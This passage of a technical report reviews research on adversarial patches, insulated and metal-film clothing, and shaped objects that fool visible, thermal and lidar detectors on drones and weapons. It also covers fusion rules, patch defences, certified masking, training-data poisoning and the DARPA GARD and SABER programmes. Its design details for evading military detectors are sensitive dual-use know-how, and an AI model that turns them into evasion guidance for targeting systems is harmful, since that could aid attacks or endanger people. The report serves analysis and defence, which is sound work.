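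The designers had full access to the tracker and to copies of the software for the first two checks. They ran those tests on recorded video and tried none of the checks on the commercial drones. A check unknown to the pattern's designer might work considerably better.

Someone also has to decide what the weapon does after an alarm. If the drone breaks off the attack, the pattern has protected its wearer as well as if it had gone unnoticed. The drone could instead refer the decision to its operator, but only while the radio link works.

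### How consumer drones differ from weapons

Consumer drones that follow people usually stay within about 20 metres. In video from a 4K phone camera, the umbrellas worked well up to that distance and sometimes at 30 or 40 metres. According to Xie and colleagues, a police drone with a powerful zoom lens can read a number plate from about 250 metres and track a vehicle from almost 5 kilometres. The Ukrainian drone tested near Kyiv can take over the steering at 500 metres. At that distance, the hypothetical camera used earlier would record a one-metre umbrella as about three pixels. A zoom lens would resolve more of the pattern, but nobody has published a flight test of the umbrella against a drone with such a lens.

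The person with the umbrella also had more time than an attack might allow. They knew that a drone was hovering nearby and could aim the pattern at it. The effect weakened considerably when the aim was off by 30 degrees, and an attack drone can cross the last 20 metres in under a second.

Most importantly, drawing a drone nearer defeats its purpose when it is meant to follow at a distance, but an attack drone is supposed to close in on its target. An attack drone that locked on to a spot on the umbrella would still hit the person underneath. To protect that person, the pattern would have to move the lock away from both the person and the umbrella, and none of the umbrella flights tested that.

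## Tests on systems with more than one sensor

A second sensor usually defeats an ordinary printed pattern, because ink changes an object's colour but does little to its heat or shape. It is much less effective against a pattern designed to fool both sensors. In one trial, clothing made of printed fabric and metal film hid people from combined visible and thermal detectors in about three quarters of images, at distances of up to 15 metres. The benefit also depends on how the software combines the two sensors' outputs, and the combination rule that is hardest to evade also produces the most false targets.

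### What each sensor measures

A printed patch affects visible-light cameras most, because they record reflected light and ink changes which colours a surface reflects.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, so it works in complete darkness. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how readily the material radiates. Shiny metal has a low emissivity and mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total is roughly

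$$J=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_{\text{env}}^4$$

*J* is the power leaving each square metre of the surface, *ε* is the surface's emissivity, *T* is its temperature, and *T*_env is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, with both temperatures in kelvin. *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. Most inks and fabrics have similar, high emissivities, and ink on a shirt is as warm as the shirt. A brightly coloured pattern therefore usually looks like a plain warm surface in a thermal image.

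Sunlight can make an exception. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, printed colours on foam boards and recorded them with both kinds of camera. Black absorbed more heat than white, and green more than red, so the print was visible in the thermal image too. In their model, the surface warms up until it loses heat as fast as it absorbs sunlight:

$$\varepsilon\sigma\,(T_s^4-T_a^4)=\alpha G$$

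Here *T_s* is the temperature of the surface and *T_a* that of the air, both in kelvin. *α* is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white, and *G* is the power of the sunlight per square metre. On a 20°C day with strong sun (*G* = 800) and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives 110°C for black and 47°C for white. Real boards stay much cooler because the air cools them, an effect the formula leaves out. The formula also gives every colour the same temperature at night, when *G* is zero and a thermal camera is most useful.

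Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away, and many measurements together produce a cloud of points that traces the object's shape. Ink may strengthen or weaken a reflection, but it doesn't move the points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and can also measure how fast an object is approaching. Ordinary ink and cloth barely affect radio waves, so radar mostly detects the body or vehicle underneath.

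### Where the software combines the sensors

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides visible-thermal detectors into four types. Early fusion combines the visible and thermal images before a single model analyses them. Mid-fusion extracts features from each image separately and merges them inside the model. Late fusion runs two detectors and merges their predictions. The fourth type also runs two detectors but keeps their results separate, so another program or a person has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

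With early and mid-fusion, the model learns from its training images how much to rely on each sensor, without a written rule for handling conflicting images. Its developer may not know how it will react when a person is obvious in one image and missing from the other.

With late fusion, the developer chooses the rule. One way to merge the visible score *p_v* and the thermal score *p_t* for the same box is

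$$p=\frac{p_v\,p_t}{p_v\,p_t+(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}$$

This assumes that the two sensors make independent errors and that a person and empty background are equally likely before looking. Suppose the thermal detector gives a person a score of 0.9. If a patch lowers the visible score to 0.2, the merged score is 0.69, which is still a detection at a threshold of 0.5. If the patch lowers the visible score to 0.05, the merged score falls to 0.32 and the system misses the person, even though the thermal score is still 0.9.

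### One detection or two

Simpler rules accept a target if either sensor detects it, or only if both do. Suppose each sensor normally detects a person 90 percent of the time, and a patch cuts visible-light detection to 20 percent without affecting the thermal camera. Suppose also that the visible detector raises a false alarm in 2 percent of cases and the thermal detector in 5 percent. If the sensors' results are independent, then

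$$P_{\text{either}}=1-(1-v)(1-t),\qquad P_{\text{both}}=v\,t$$

where *v* and *t* are the chances that the visible and thermal detectors report a target.

| | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Detection without the patch | 99% | 81% |
| Detection with the patch | 92% | 18% |
| False alarms | 6.9% | 0.1% |

The patch has little effect on a weapon that accepts a detection from either sensor, but it defeats one that requires both sensors to agree. However, accepting either sensor causes more false alarms. Among 1,000 civilian vehicles, the weapon would mark about 69 as targets, compared with one if both sensors had to agree. An army that changes its software to resist patches could therefore make wrongful attacks much more likely, especially if no person checks the target.

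Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. A distant person is small in both images, and a tractor with a hot engine may look like a military truck in both. The table's most reassuring figure, the false alarm rate when both sensors must agree, depends most on this assumption. If the sensors' errors overlap as much as possible, that rate rises to 2 percent, 20 times the value given. Detection with the patch changes much less, to 90 percent when either sensor is enough and 20 percent when both must agree.

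Requiring the cameras to agree also causes problems at night, when a visible-light camera may record very little. The developer could let the thermal camera decide alone after dark, but would then lose the protection against false alarms.

### Patterns made of heat

A thermal pattern needs differences in temperature or material, so the first physical attack on a thermal person detector used light bulbs. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) fixed the bulbs to a 35 cm square of cardboard. Each bulb appears in the thermal image as a soft warm spot, and the researchers used a computer to choose the spots' positions. They attacked a version of YOLOv3 retrained on thermal images.

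For the physical test, people walked the same route three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. The researchers made 20 videos at distances of 3 to 15 metres and used 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulbs lowered average precision (AP) by 34 percent and the blank board lowered it by 15 percent, so slightly more than half the effect came from the pattern. In digital tests, the drops were 64 and 30 percent.

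The board worked only when seen from near the front. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, describes a shirt with pieces of aerogel, an insulating material, arranged like the squares of a QR code. In physical tests the shirt lowered YOLOv3's AP by 65 percent, compared with 28 percent for a random arrangement and 23 percent for clothing insulated all over. The arrangement of the heat mattered more than the amount for fooling this detector. Full insulation hides more heat, but it probably leaves a cool body with a recognisable outline and a warm head and hands.

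The shirt's insulation was on the outside and looked strange. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the insulation inside an ordinary-looking coat and optimised its layout on a 3D model of a clothed person. The team filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera and took 6,000 images from the videos. The table shows how often YOLOv9 missed the wearer, in percent.

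| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 8 |
| Insulation placed at random | 27 | 23 |
| Insulation placed by optimisation | 80 | 77 |

The controls are good, and most of the effect comes from the optimised layout. But the team counted a person as missed unless the detector's confidence reached 0.7, which is a fairly high threshold, so a weapon with a lower one would find more of the wearers.

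The coat's success rate fell from 81 percent to 61 percent when the volunteers stood with their arms crossed. In air above about 30°C, the insulated areas are nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. The effect also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. Thermal cameras often have fewer pixels than visible-light ones, and the camera that took the team's training images records 640 pixels across a 45-degree view. With that camera, each 6 cm square of insulation spans about six pixels at 8 metres and one at 50 metres.

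Thermal patterns, like printed ones, transfer unevenly between detectors. In physical tests, the coat optimised against YOLOv9 hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50 percent of cases and from DINO, a transformer detector, in 19 percent. A coat optimised against three detectors at once raised these rates to 68 and 57 percent.

All three designs target only the thermal camera. In visible light the coat looks like any other coat, so a normal detector should find its wearer easily. A system that accepts a detection from either camera would therefore defeat the coat, as it would defeat most printed shirts.

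### Clothing that fools both cameras

A patch meant to fool both a visible-light camera and an infrared camera has to work in two images at once, and changes that help in one may do nothing in the other. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised the patch's shape, because both cameras can record an outline if the material differs from its surroundings in both colour and heat. They report success rates of 73.33 and 69.17 percent. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a printed poster with a cold layer behind it, whose thermal and visible patterns were optimised one after the other.

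The most thorough physical trial is the one by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, who made a shirt and trousers from printed fabric and thin aluminium film. The film looks cool in a thermal image, but it covers whatever is printed beneath it. Each small square *i* of the garment therefore has to be one or the other:

$$X_i=p_i\,(c_i,\,h_{\text{body}})+(1-p_i)\,(c_{\text{film}},\,h_{\text{film}})$$

*X_i* is the square's appearance to the two cameras. If *p_i* is 1, the square has a printed colour *c_i* and the thermal brightness of the warm body, *h*_body. If *p_i* is 0, it has the fixed colour and thermal brightness of the film. A square of film used to improve the thermal pattern can't show a printed colour for the visible pattern, so the computer optimised both patterns together.

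The team recorded 116 videos of five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and sampled 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The controls were ordinary clothes, a random arrangement of print and film, and a hand-held patch from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), a companion to Wei's paper. The table shows how often each detector missed the person, in percent.

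| Worn or held | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Random print and film | 16 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Hand-held patch | 33 | 33 | 28 | 21 | 22 |
| Optimised clothes | 74 | 77 | 79 | 61 | 64 |

The random clothes did no better than ordinary ones, so neither the film nor the busy print hid anyone by itself. The hand-held patch did much worse than Wei's published figures suggest. The camera positions may be part of the reason, since Zhu and colleagues say such flat patches work only from a narrow range of angles.

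The three fused models missed people in the optimised clothes more often than either single-camera detector did. The models differ in other ways, and the fused ones also missed more people in ordinary clothes, so the trial doesn't prove that fusion made them easier to fool. Still, it shows that combining sensors inside one model doesn't automatically protect it.

Keeping the decisions separate would have helped more. The fused models found the wearer in 21 to 27 percent of images. A system that accepted a detection from either the visible or the thermal detector would have found the wearer in 61 percent if the two missed people independently, and in 39 percent even if their misses overlapped as much as possible. It would also have produced the extra false alarms described in the earlier example.

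The type of fusion also affects how well a pattern transfers between detectors. In digital tests, a pattern made for an early-fusion detector fooled a mid-fusion detector in 99 percent of cases, but a late-fusion detector in only 11 percent. Against separate visible and thermal detectors it succeeded in 1 percent, apparently counting only cases where both missed the person. A designer who doesn't know how a weapon combines its sensors could easily make a pattern for the wrong kind of detector.

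When the team optimised a pattern against all four types together, it succeeded in at least 96 percent of digital cases against each type and in 76 to 99 percent against four unseen systems. Those rates would be lower on real clothes, since the average for patterns tested on the systems they were optimised against fell from 99.6 percent in digital tests to 71 percent in physical ones.

### Cars seen by visible and thermal drone cameras

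The clothing trials used cameras near the ground. Long and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, attacked detectors used to find cars from above, making use of how printed colours heat up. They trained a small network to predict how each printed colour would look in a thermal image, so they could optimise one print for both visible-light and thermal cameras.

In digital tests on DroneVehicle, a public collection of paired drone images, the patch hid 58 to 70 percent of the cars that four detectors had found without it. Random patches hid 2 to 11 percent. When the team left out the thermal prediction, the patch's success rate against YOLOv5 on the team's own thermal drone images fell from 74 to 21 percent. A colour pattern has little effect on a thermal camera unless it is designed for one.

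On the team's own images, the patch succeeded against YOLOv5 in 69.2 percent of visible cases and 73.8 percent of thermal ones. The paper's overall success rate of 71.5 percent is exactly the average of the two, so it doesn't appear to be the share of cars that escaped both cameras. If the misses are independent, only 51 percent of the cars would escape both, and a system that accepts a detection from either camera would find the other 49 percent.

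Long and colleagues also put 1.2-metre printed boards on the roofs of real cars and filmed them with commercial drones carrying visible-light and thermal cameras. Their example images show detectors missing the car from 10 to 80 metres away, and they report that three patches worked at distances of up to 90 or 100 metres. They don't give success rates at those distances, so the boards' reliability is hard to judge. A separate comparison, labelled as real-world, gives the optimised patch a success rate of 71.5 percent in visible light and 75.6 percent in thermal images, while plain coloured boards reach at most 11 percent. But the optimised patch's two figures also appear among the digital results, so they are weak evidence about the drone tests.

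A print that relies on sunlight will change with the weather and the time of day. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by combining materials with different emissivities, such as polished aluminium (about 0.15) and ceramic (about 0.90). Its digital patches succeeded in 64 to 82 percent of cases against five detectors on DroneVehicle. The rates were 54 to 59 percent across simulated scenes including snow, desert and a city at night, compared with about 1 percent for random patches. Its figures for several older methods match those in *CDUPatch* to the decimal, so they don't count as a second measurement.

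They argue that a change in temperature brightens or dims the whole thermal pattern but preserves the contrast between its materials. Their simulation uses only the radiation that a surface emits, on the grounds that this dominates when the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. If reflected radiation is included, the contrast between two materials at the same temperature is

$$\Delta J=(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4-T_{\text{env}}^4)$$

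The contrast between ceramic and aluminium disappears when the patch is as warm as the surroundings it reflects. With surroundings at 27°C, the two materials differ by about 101 watts per square metre on a roof at 47°C, but by only 24 on a roof at 32°C. Leaving out reflected radiation would give differences of 446 and 368, which makes the contrast look much more stable than it is. A roof that faces a cold, clear sky might keep more of its contrast. The published results are all simulated, and only a physical test could settle how well the materials work.

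### Objects that fool a camera and lidar

The experiments with cameras and lidar come from research on self-driving cars. A flat print doesn't change where lidar's laser points fall, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, optimised the shape of a solid object. Bending the object's surface changes both those points and how the object looks to the camera.

Optimising a shape is harder than optimising colours, because lidar software often divides space into cells and summarises the points in each one. Moving a surface by a millimetre may leave every point in the same cell, leaving the optimiser no gradient to follow. The team had to design its method around this problem, then 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real lidar and camera equipment. It reports that the attack still worked and transferred to other fusion algorithms.

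That object hides only itself, so it mainly endangers a car that might drive into it. Someone trying to protect a truck would need to hide the truck. According to Zhu and colleagues, Tu and colleagues hid a car model from a lidar detector in a digital test by adding an optimised shape to its roof. A camouflage net would be a useful control, since it also changes a vehicle's shape.

An attacker may not have to fool the lidar. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on camera-lidar models through the camera alone. Lidar supplies most of the information about distance, but when the researchers attached a patch to the target vehicle, a fused model could miss the vehicle even though the lidar data was intact. The merged-score example above shows how this can happen, although a model that fuses features learns a much more complicated rule.

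Other attacks interfere with the lidar sensor directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, cites work on making lidar miss real objects. Some of these attacks use lasers that have to be aimed at the sensor, which makes them a different kind of threat from a patch on a coat or vehicle.

### Weapons with only one camera

Every extra sensor adds to a drone's price, weight and power use, and gives the onboard computer more data to process. A surveillance drone can spread the added price over many flights, but an attack drone usually destroys itself on its first successful one, so manufacturers of cheap attack drones have a strong reason to fit a single camera. The Russian V2U, for example, reportedly has one visible-light image sensor, and its laser altimeter does not produce images.

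The difficulties described above don't apply to a printed pattern used against a drone with only a visible-light camera. If the drone's only camera is thermal, the same pattern will probably have no effect, particularly at night. The wearer usually can't know which camera a drone has, and clothing that works against both types is harder to make and has been effective only at short range.

Larger weapons have more room for several sensors, but none of these studies tested a military system that combines them. Even the team from the Chinese Academy of Military Science flew commercial drones and attacked versions of public detectors. This research does not show how a weapon's own software would weigh a clear thermal image against a misleading visible one.

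## Defences and how armed forces test them

Software defences can restore much of a detector's accuracy against the kinds of patch their developers studied. They work less well against unfamiliar patterns and against patches designed by people who know the defence. Some defences offer mathematical guarantees, but only against small patches, and there is no public record of any defence being tested on a fielded weapon. Software defences matter most for cheap drones, whose makers cannot easily add a second sensor.

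### Training on patched images

The most direct defence changes only how the detector learns. The developer pastes patches onto training images of people or vehicles, keeps the correct labels, and trains the detector until it finds the objects anyway. Adversarial training repeats this in rounds. The computer optimises a patch against the current detector, trains the detector on that patch, then optimises a new patch against the improved detector:

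$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(h_\theta(M(p,x)),\,y)\big]$$

*M* pastes the pattern *p* onto image *x*, *h* is the detector with weights *θ*, and *y* is the correct list of objects. 𝓛_det is the detector's error, which the patch raises and training lowers. All the extra computation happens before deployment, so the finished detector runs at its usual speed, which is an advantage on a small drone.

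A detector trained on patched images may learn only the patterns it trained on. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the largest comparison of patch defences so far. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods, using full access to 11 detectors, and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. One defence, Ad-YOLO, trains on patched images and gives the detector an additional class for patches. It raised average precision (AP) for people from a mean of 31 out of 100 to 63. But its AP was only 18 against Wu's "invisibility cloak" and 8 against Xu's T-shirt, two clothing patterns from outside the collection. Retraining it on part of the new collection raised these scores to only 22 and 38.

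### Finding the patch and covering it

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean up the image first. A separate program blanks out the suspected patch, and the detector then analyses the rest of the image. This can work because covering part of a person impairs detection much less than an optimised pattern does, as the Leuven team's tests with random noise showed.

The programs look for different signs of a patch. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels change sharply. SAC uses a network that labels each pixel as patch or background. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and don't belong to the scene, and outlines them with a large segmentation model. NutNet uses a generative model of ordinary images and blanks out whatever fits it badly. The table gives some of Zheng and colleagues' results for patches that hide people.

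| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | not reported | – |
| SAC | 61 | 21 | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63 | 27 | 62 ms |
| LGS | 72 | 30 | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 47 | 459 ms |
| PAD | 76 | 41 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 77 | 56 | 71 ms |

NAPGuard, which trains a detector to find patches, located them most accurately, but NutNet did more to restore the detection of people. A developer who measured only how accurately each program located patches would therefore have chosen a less effective defence.

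Some of these programs are too slow for a weapon. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 2 metres while NutNet processes an image and more than 800 metres while PAD does. The researchers measured these processing times on their own computers, and a drone's processor would probably be slower.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, often evaded the defences. Against one such design, SAC left AP unchanged at 73 and NAPGuard raised it only to 81. However, that design was a weak attack even without a defence. More conventional patches had lowered the undefended detectors' AP to between 34 and 44. Making a patch look natural seems to weaken it considerably, at least with these methods.

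Retraining three of the defences on the new collection raised their AP by an average of 15 points. The average gain was about 10 points on the five kinds of patch in the collection and 29 on Wu's and Xu's patterns, which were not in it. Much of that 29-point average comes from one result, the rise in SAC's AP against Wu's pattern from 4 to 71. Variety in the training patches clearly helps, but how much depends heavily on how badly a defence did before.

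Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them 540 times with a phone, at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences that worked in digital tests generally worked on these photographs too, although scores were 30 to 50 percent lower when the patch was within 30 degrees of face-on. PAD scored below several weaker defences because it often mistook people for patches and blanked them out. A weapon with that fault would fail to detect people who weren't wearing a patch.

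### A guarantee for small patches

These results cover only the patches that researchers tried. A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a given image, whatever the patch's colours or position. The best-known certified defence for classifiers is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes as the state of the art for images with a single label.

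PatchCleanser hides one part of the image after another and compares the classifier's outputs. Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels showing a tank, and a patch can cover at most two neighbouring pixels. Five masks, each two pixels wide, hide pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6 in turn. Wherever the patch is, one of these masks hides it completely.

To certify the image, the developer takes the clean version and tries every mask alone and every pair of masks, 15 combinations in all. If the classifier answers "tank" every time, the image has a certificate. In symbols, the requirement is

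$$F(x\odot m_0\odot m_1)=y\qquad\text{for all } m_0,m_1\in\mathcal{M}$$

where *F* is the classifier, *x* the clean image, *y* its correct label and 𝓜 the set of masks. The symbol ⊙ means that a mask blanks out its part of the image. Choosing the same mask twice covers the case of one mask.

Now suppose an enemy puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4 that makes the classifier output "tractor". The program applies the five masks in turn. Four leave some of the patch visible, and the output may still be "tractor". The mask over pixels 3–4 hides the whole patch, so the output is "tank". Because the outputs differ, the program keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others. With the patch hidden, these masked images are the same as those the developer tested using the clean image, so every output is "tank". The program reports a tank because the output stayed the same throughout this second round.

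A better-designed patch might produce a third answer, "bus", when the program hides pixels 1–2. The program checks this answer in the same way. Adding the mask over pixels 3–4 hides the patch and changes the answer to "tank", so the program rejects "bus". If no minority answer passes the check, the program returns the majority answer. On a certified image, that answer must be correct, because a correct minority answer would have passed. This guarantee holds even if the patch's designer knows how the program works.

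On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly. It certified 62.1 percent, meaning it guaranteed a correct classification despite a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. The 21.8-point difference consists of images it classified correctly without a patch but could not certify. Earlier certified methods reached only about 55 percent accuracy on ordinary images, while undefended classifiers reach 80 to 90 percent.

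### What limits the certificate

A developer with little computing power can use fewer masks, but each must then be larger. If the masks start *s* pixels apart and the patch is up to *p* pixels wide, each mask has to be at least

$$m=p+s-1$$

pixels wide. In the six-pixel example, three masks of three pixels would do instead of five masks of two. But the first and last of them together would hide the whole row, and no classifier can recognise a tank in a blank image.

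The same problem appears at realistic sizes. In an image 224 pixels square, a patch covering 2 percent is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the masks must be 64 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 16 percent of the image. If the patch is twice as wide, the masks grow to 90 pixels and two can hide 32 percent. The classifier then makes more mistakes on the masked images, and the developer can certify fewer images.

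The method also slows classification. With those 36 masks, the classifier runs 36 times on an image if all the answers agree, and up to 1,296 times if they don't. An enemy who couldn't change the final answer might still delay it with a patch that makes the answers disagree. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts the method so that it can mask the network's intermediate features instead of the original image, as part of an attempt to balance robustness, accuracy and computing time.

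Patch size is the most serious limit on this guarantee for weapons. The roof patch in the Adelaide trial covered about one square metre, roughly 12 percent of a car seen from above. If a program cropped the image to the car before classifying it, the patch would take up six times the 2 percent share in the ImageNet result. Clothing that covers 85 percent of the body is far outside the guarantee. The certificate also applies only to test images whose correct labels the developer knows. It estimates how robust the classifier will be in use, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any particular image taken in combat.

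### Masking for detectors

A detector needs a different method because it has to find several objects and draw a box around each. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out everything on one side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on every masked copy. If a person wears a small patch on the chest, some copies hide the patch but still show the head and shoulders, or the legs. ObjectSeeker collects the boxes from all the copies and removes duplicates. It can certify an object if the detector finds enough of it in a copy where the patch cannot appear.

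The guarantee covers patches that hide objects, but not patches that create false ones. Running the detector on many copies may give a false target more chances to appear. The method also does not help against a full suit of patterned clothing, since every copy that shows the person also shows the pattern.

Zheng and colleagues compared *ObjectSeeker* with uncertified defences when each image contained one patch. YOLOv3's AP was 32 without a defence, 69 with *ObjectSeeker* and 87 with NutNet, one of the uncertified defences. These figures come from one attack method, while *ObjectSeeker*'s guarantee applies to every patch within its limits, including ones nobody has designed yet, so NutNet is not necessarily safer. The 18-point gap shows how much average performance a developer currently gives up to get a guarantee. *ObjectSeeker* also slows rapidly as the number of patches it has to allow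 for increases.

### A patch as a sign of a target

A patch that hides a truck from one program may itself be easy for another to detect. Van Etten tested this idea at In-Q-Tel, a US investment firm that works with the intelligence agencies. For *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he took ten patches from earlier papers, at least one of which had reported that its simulated patches fooled aircraft detectors. He digitally pasted the patches into satellite images at random sizes and positions, then trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 test images, the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed patches and false alarms, was 0.999 out of 1.

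Van Etten suggests that such patches may not count as camouflage, but he trained his detector on the same ten patches it later had to find, and he left stealthier designs for later work. When Kumar and Agarwal trained programs on one patch and tested them on the same patch in other images, the best one was 98 to 100 percent accurate. A different network did best on new patches, so accuracy on known patches was a poor guide to which program would recognise unknown ones.

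A weapon could run both the ordinary detector and the patch detector on each frame. When the patch detector found a patch, the weapon would look for a vehicle or person around it and treat any match as a possible target, even if the ordinary detector had missed it. A patch would then have to fool both detectors to hide anything.

Whether a patch detection should lead to an attack depends on who uses the patterns. Suppose an area contains 20 military trucks, 10 of them patched, and 980 civilian vehicles. If the detector finds all ten patches and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the civilian vehicles, about half of the vehicles it marks are civilian. That share rises if civilians wear anti-surveillance clothing. An enemy could also lay printed patterns on empty ground to waste the other side's drones. A patch detection is therefore better used to alert an operator than to trigger an attack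 automatically.

### Designers who know the defence

An enemy who captures a drone may learn how its defence works. To allow for this, testers optimise new patches against the defence and the detector together:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(h_\theta(D(t(M(p,x))))\big)\big]$$

This attack differs from an ordinary one only in that it includes *D*, the program that cleans the image before the detector receives it, so the computer can find patterns that survive the cleaning.

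Such a test can reverse a result. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine recently published defences against faint changes to whole images. Seven of them had seemed strong because they disrupted the gradients that an attacker uses to improve a pattern. The three researchers designed attacks that worked around this disruption, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. PercepGuard, the tracking check discussed earlier, failed in much the same way when designers optimised an umbrella to defeat it.

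Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in patch defences. SAC doubled the mean AP against ordinary patches, but patches designed against it bypassed it easily. LGS was also vulnerable because it detects sharp changes between pixels. Designers can evade it by making the pattern smoother, which they often do anyway for printing.

PAD held up well, and DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, held up better than NutNet even though it had the lowest mean AP against ordinary patches. The researchers attribute this to useful gradients being hard to calculate through a complex or random program. After the 2018 results, that is a weak reason for confidence, because a better attack may get around this difficulty. They give a sounder explanation for Zmask and Jedi, which look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, so a designer who removes those properties also weakens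 the patch. But neither defence raised mean AP above 59, even against ordinary patches.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning starts before the detector is trained, unlike the attacks above, which target a finished detector. The enemy slips altered images into the training data, for example pictures of tanks with a small patch and the label "civilian car". If the attack works, the detector learns to connect the patch with the wrong label, and the enemy can later put that patch on a real tank. The poisoned training creates the weakness, so the patch doesn't need to exploit one that a detector trained on clean data would have.

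Developers of military software often rely on public datasets, so Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO in the Netherlands studied how to find poisoned images in them (*AutoDetect*, 2025). They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and first tested whether poisoning worked. When 40 percent of the training images had patches and false labels, the attack succeeded against YOLOv3 in up to 52 percent of cases. But the detector's F1 score on clean images also fell from 94 to 72, which a developer would probably notice. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, attacks on YOLOv10 never succeeded more than 10 percent of the time. The detectors also often mislabelled clean images, so the false labels may have caused more of the errors than the patch did.

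The search program AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The network is trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly. The program measures the error in small squares across the image and flags the image if any square's error is unusually high.

Liezenga and colleagues report that, on the military pictures, the program ranked a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one 94 percent of the time. PAD did so 90 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The program did little better than guessing on patches much smaller than its squares. It also needs some clean images for comparison, though the team used only 99 for the military set.

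Half of the test images were poisoned, which makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. On a set of everyday photographs, the program classified 95 percent of images correctly. At the same error rate on 10,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A person could check 590 images in a few hours, so the program might still be useful. However, the team inserted all its patches digitally and says physical patches in military scenes remain to be tested.

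### What GARD built and what SABER is meant to test

The US military's main research programme on these defences was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set it up because existing defences worked only against specific attacks that their developers had chosen beforehand (DARPA, 2019). DARPA wanted to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to build defences against broad classes of attack.

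The programme's most visible products are tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a platform for repeating tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences; APRICOT, the set of photographs of printed patches; and training material from Google. Researchers outside the programme started the toolbox, according to DARPA (2021), and GARD developed it further. The TNO team took its main patch from the toolbox.

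GARD wound down in the 2024 budget year. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. He did not name a weapon that used them or give results from one. Researchers can check the public tools, but doing so doesn't show how well any military system resists a patch.

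DARPA says on its *SABER* page that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is to form a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack real military prototypes outdoors.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two planned nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, which will probably carry visible-light and thermal cameras, lidar and radar. In the second, it tries to make autonomous rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The drones will probably have only visible-light and thermal cameras. The team may use printed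 patches, hacking, interference with sensors, or a combination.

These exercises would fill several gaps in the published research. They measure whether the mission fails rather than how often a detector misses an object in single frames. They include changing light, glare and viewing angles, and the red team's score also reflects the cost and time an attack requires. According to the call, the team will receive no model weights or passwords in advance. DARPA adds in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the exercises will compare four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". That comparison could show how much an enemy gains by capturing a drone.

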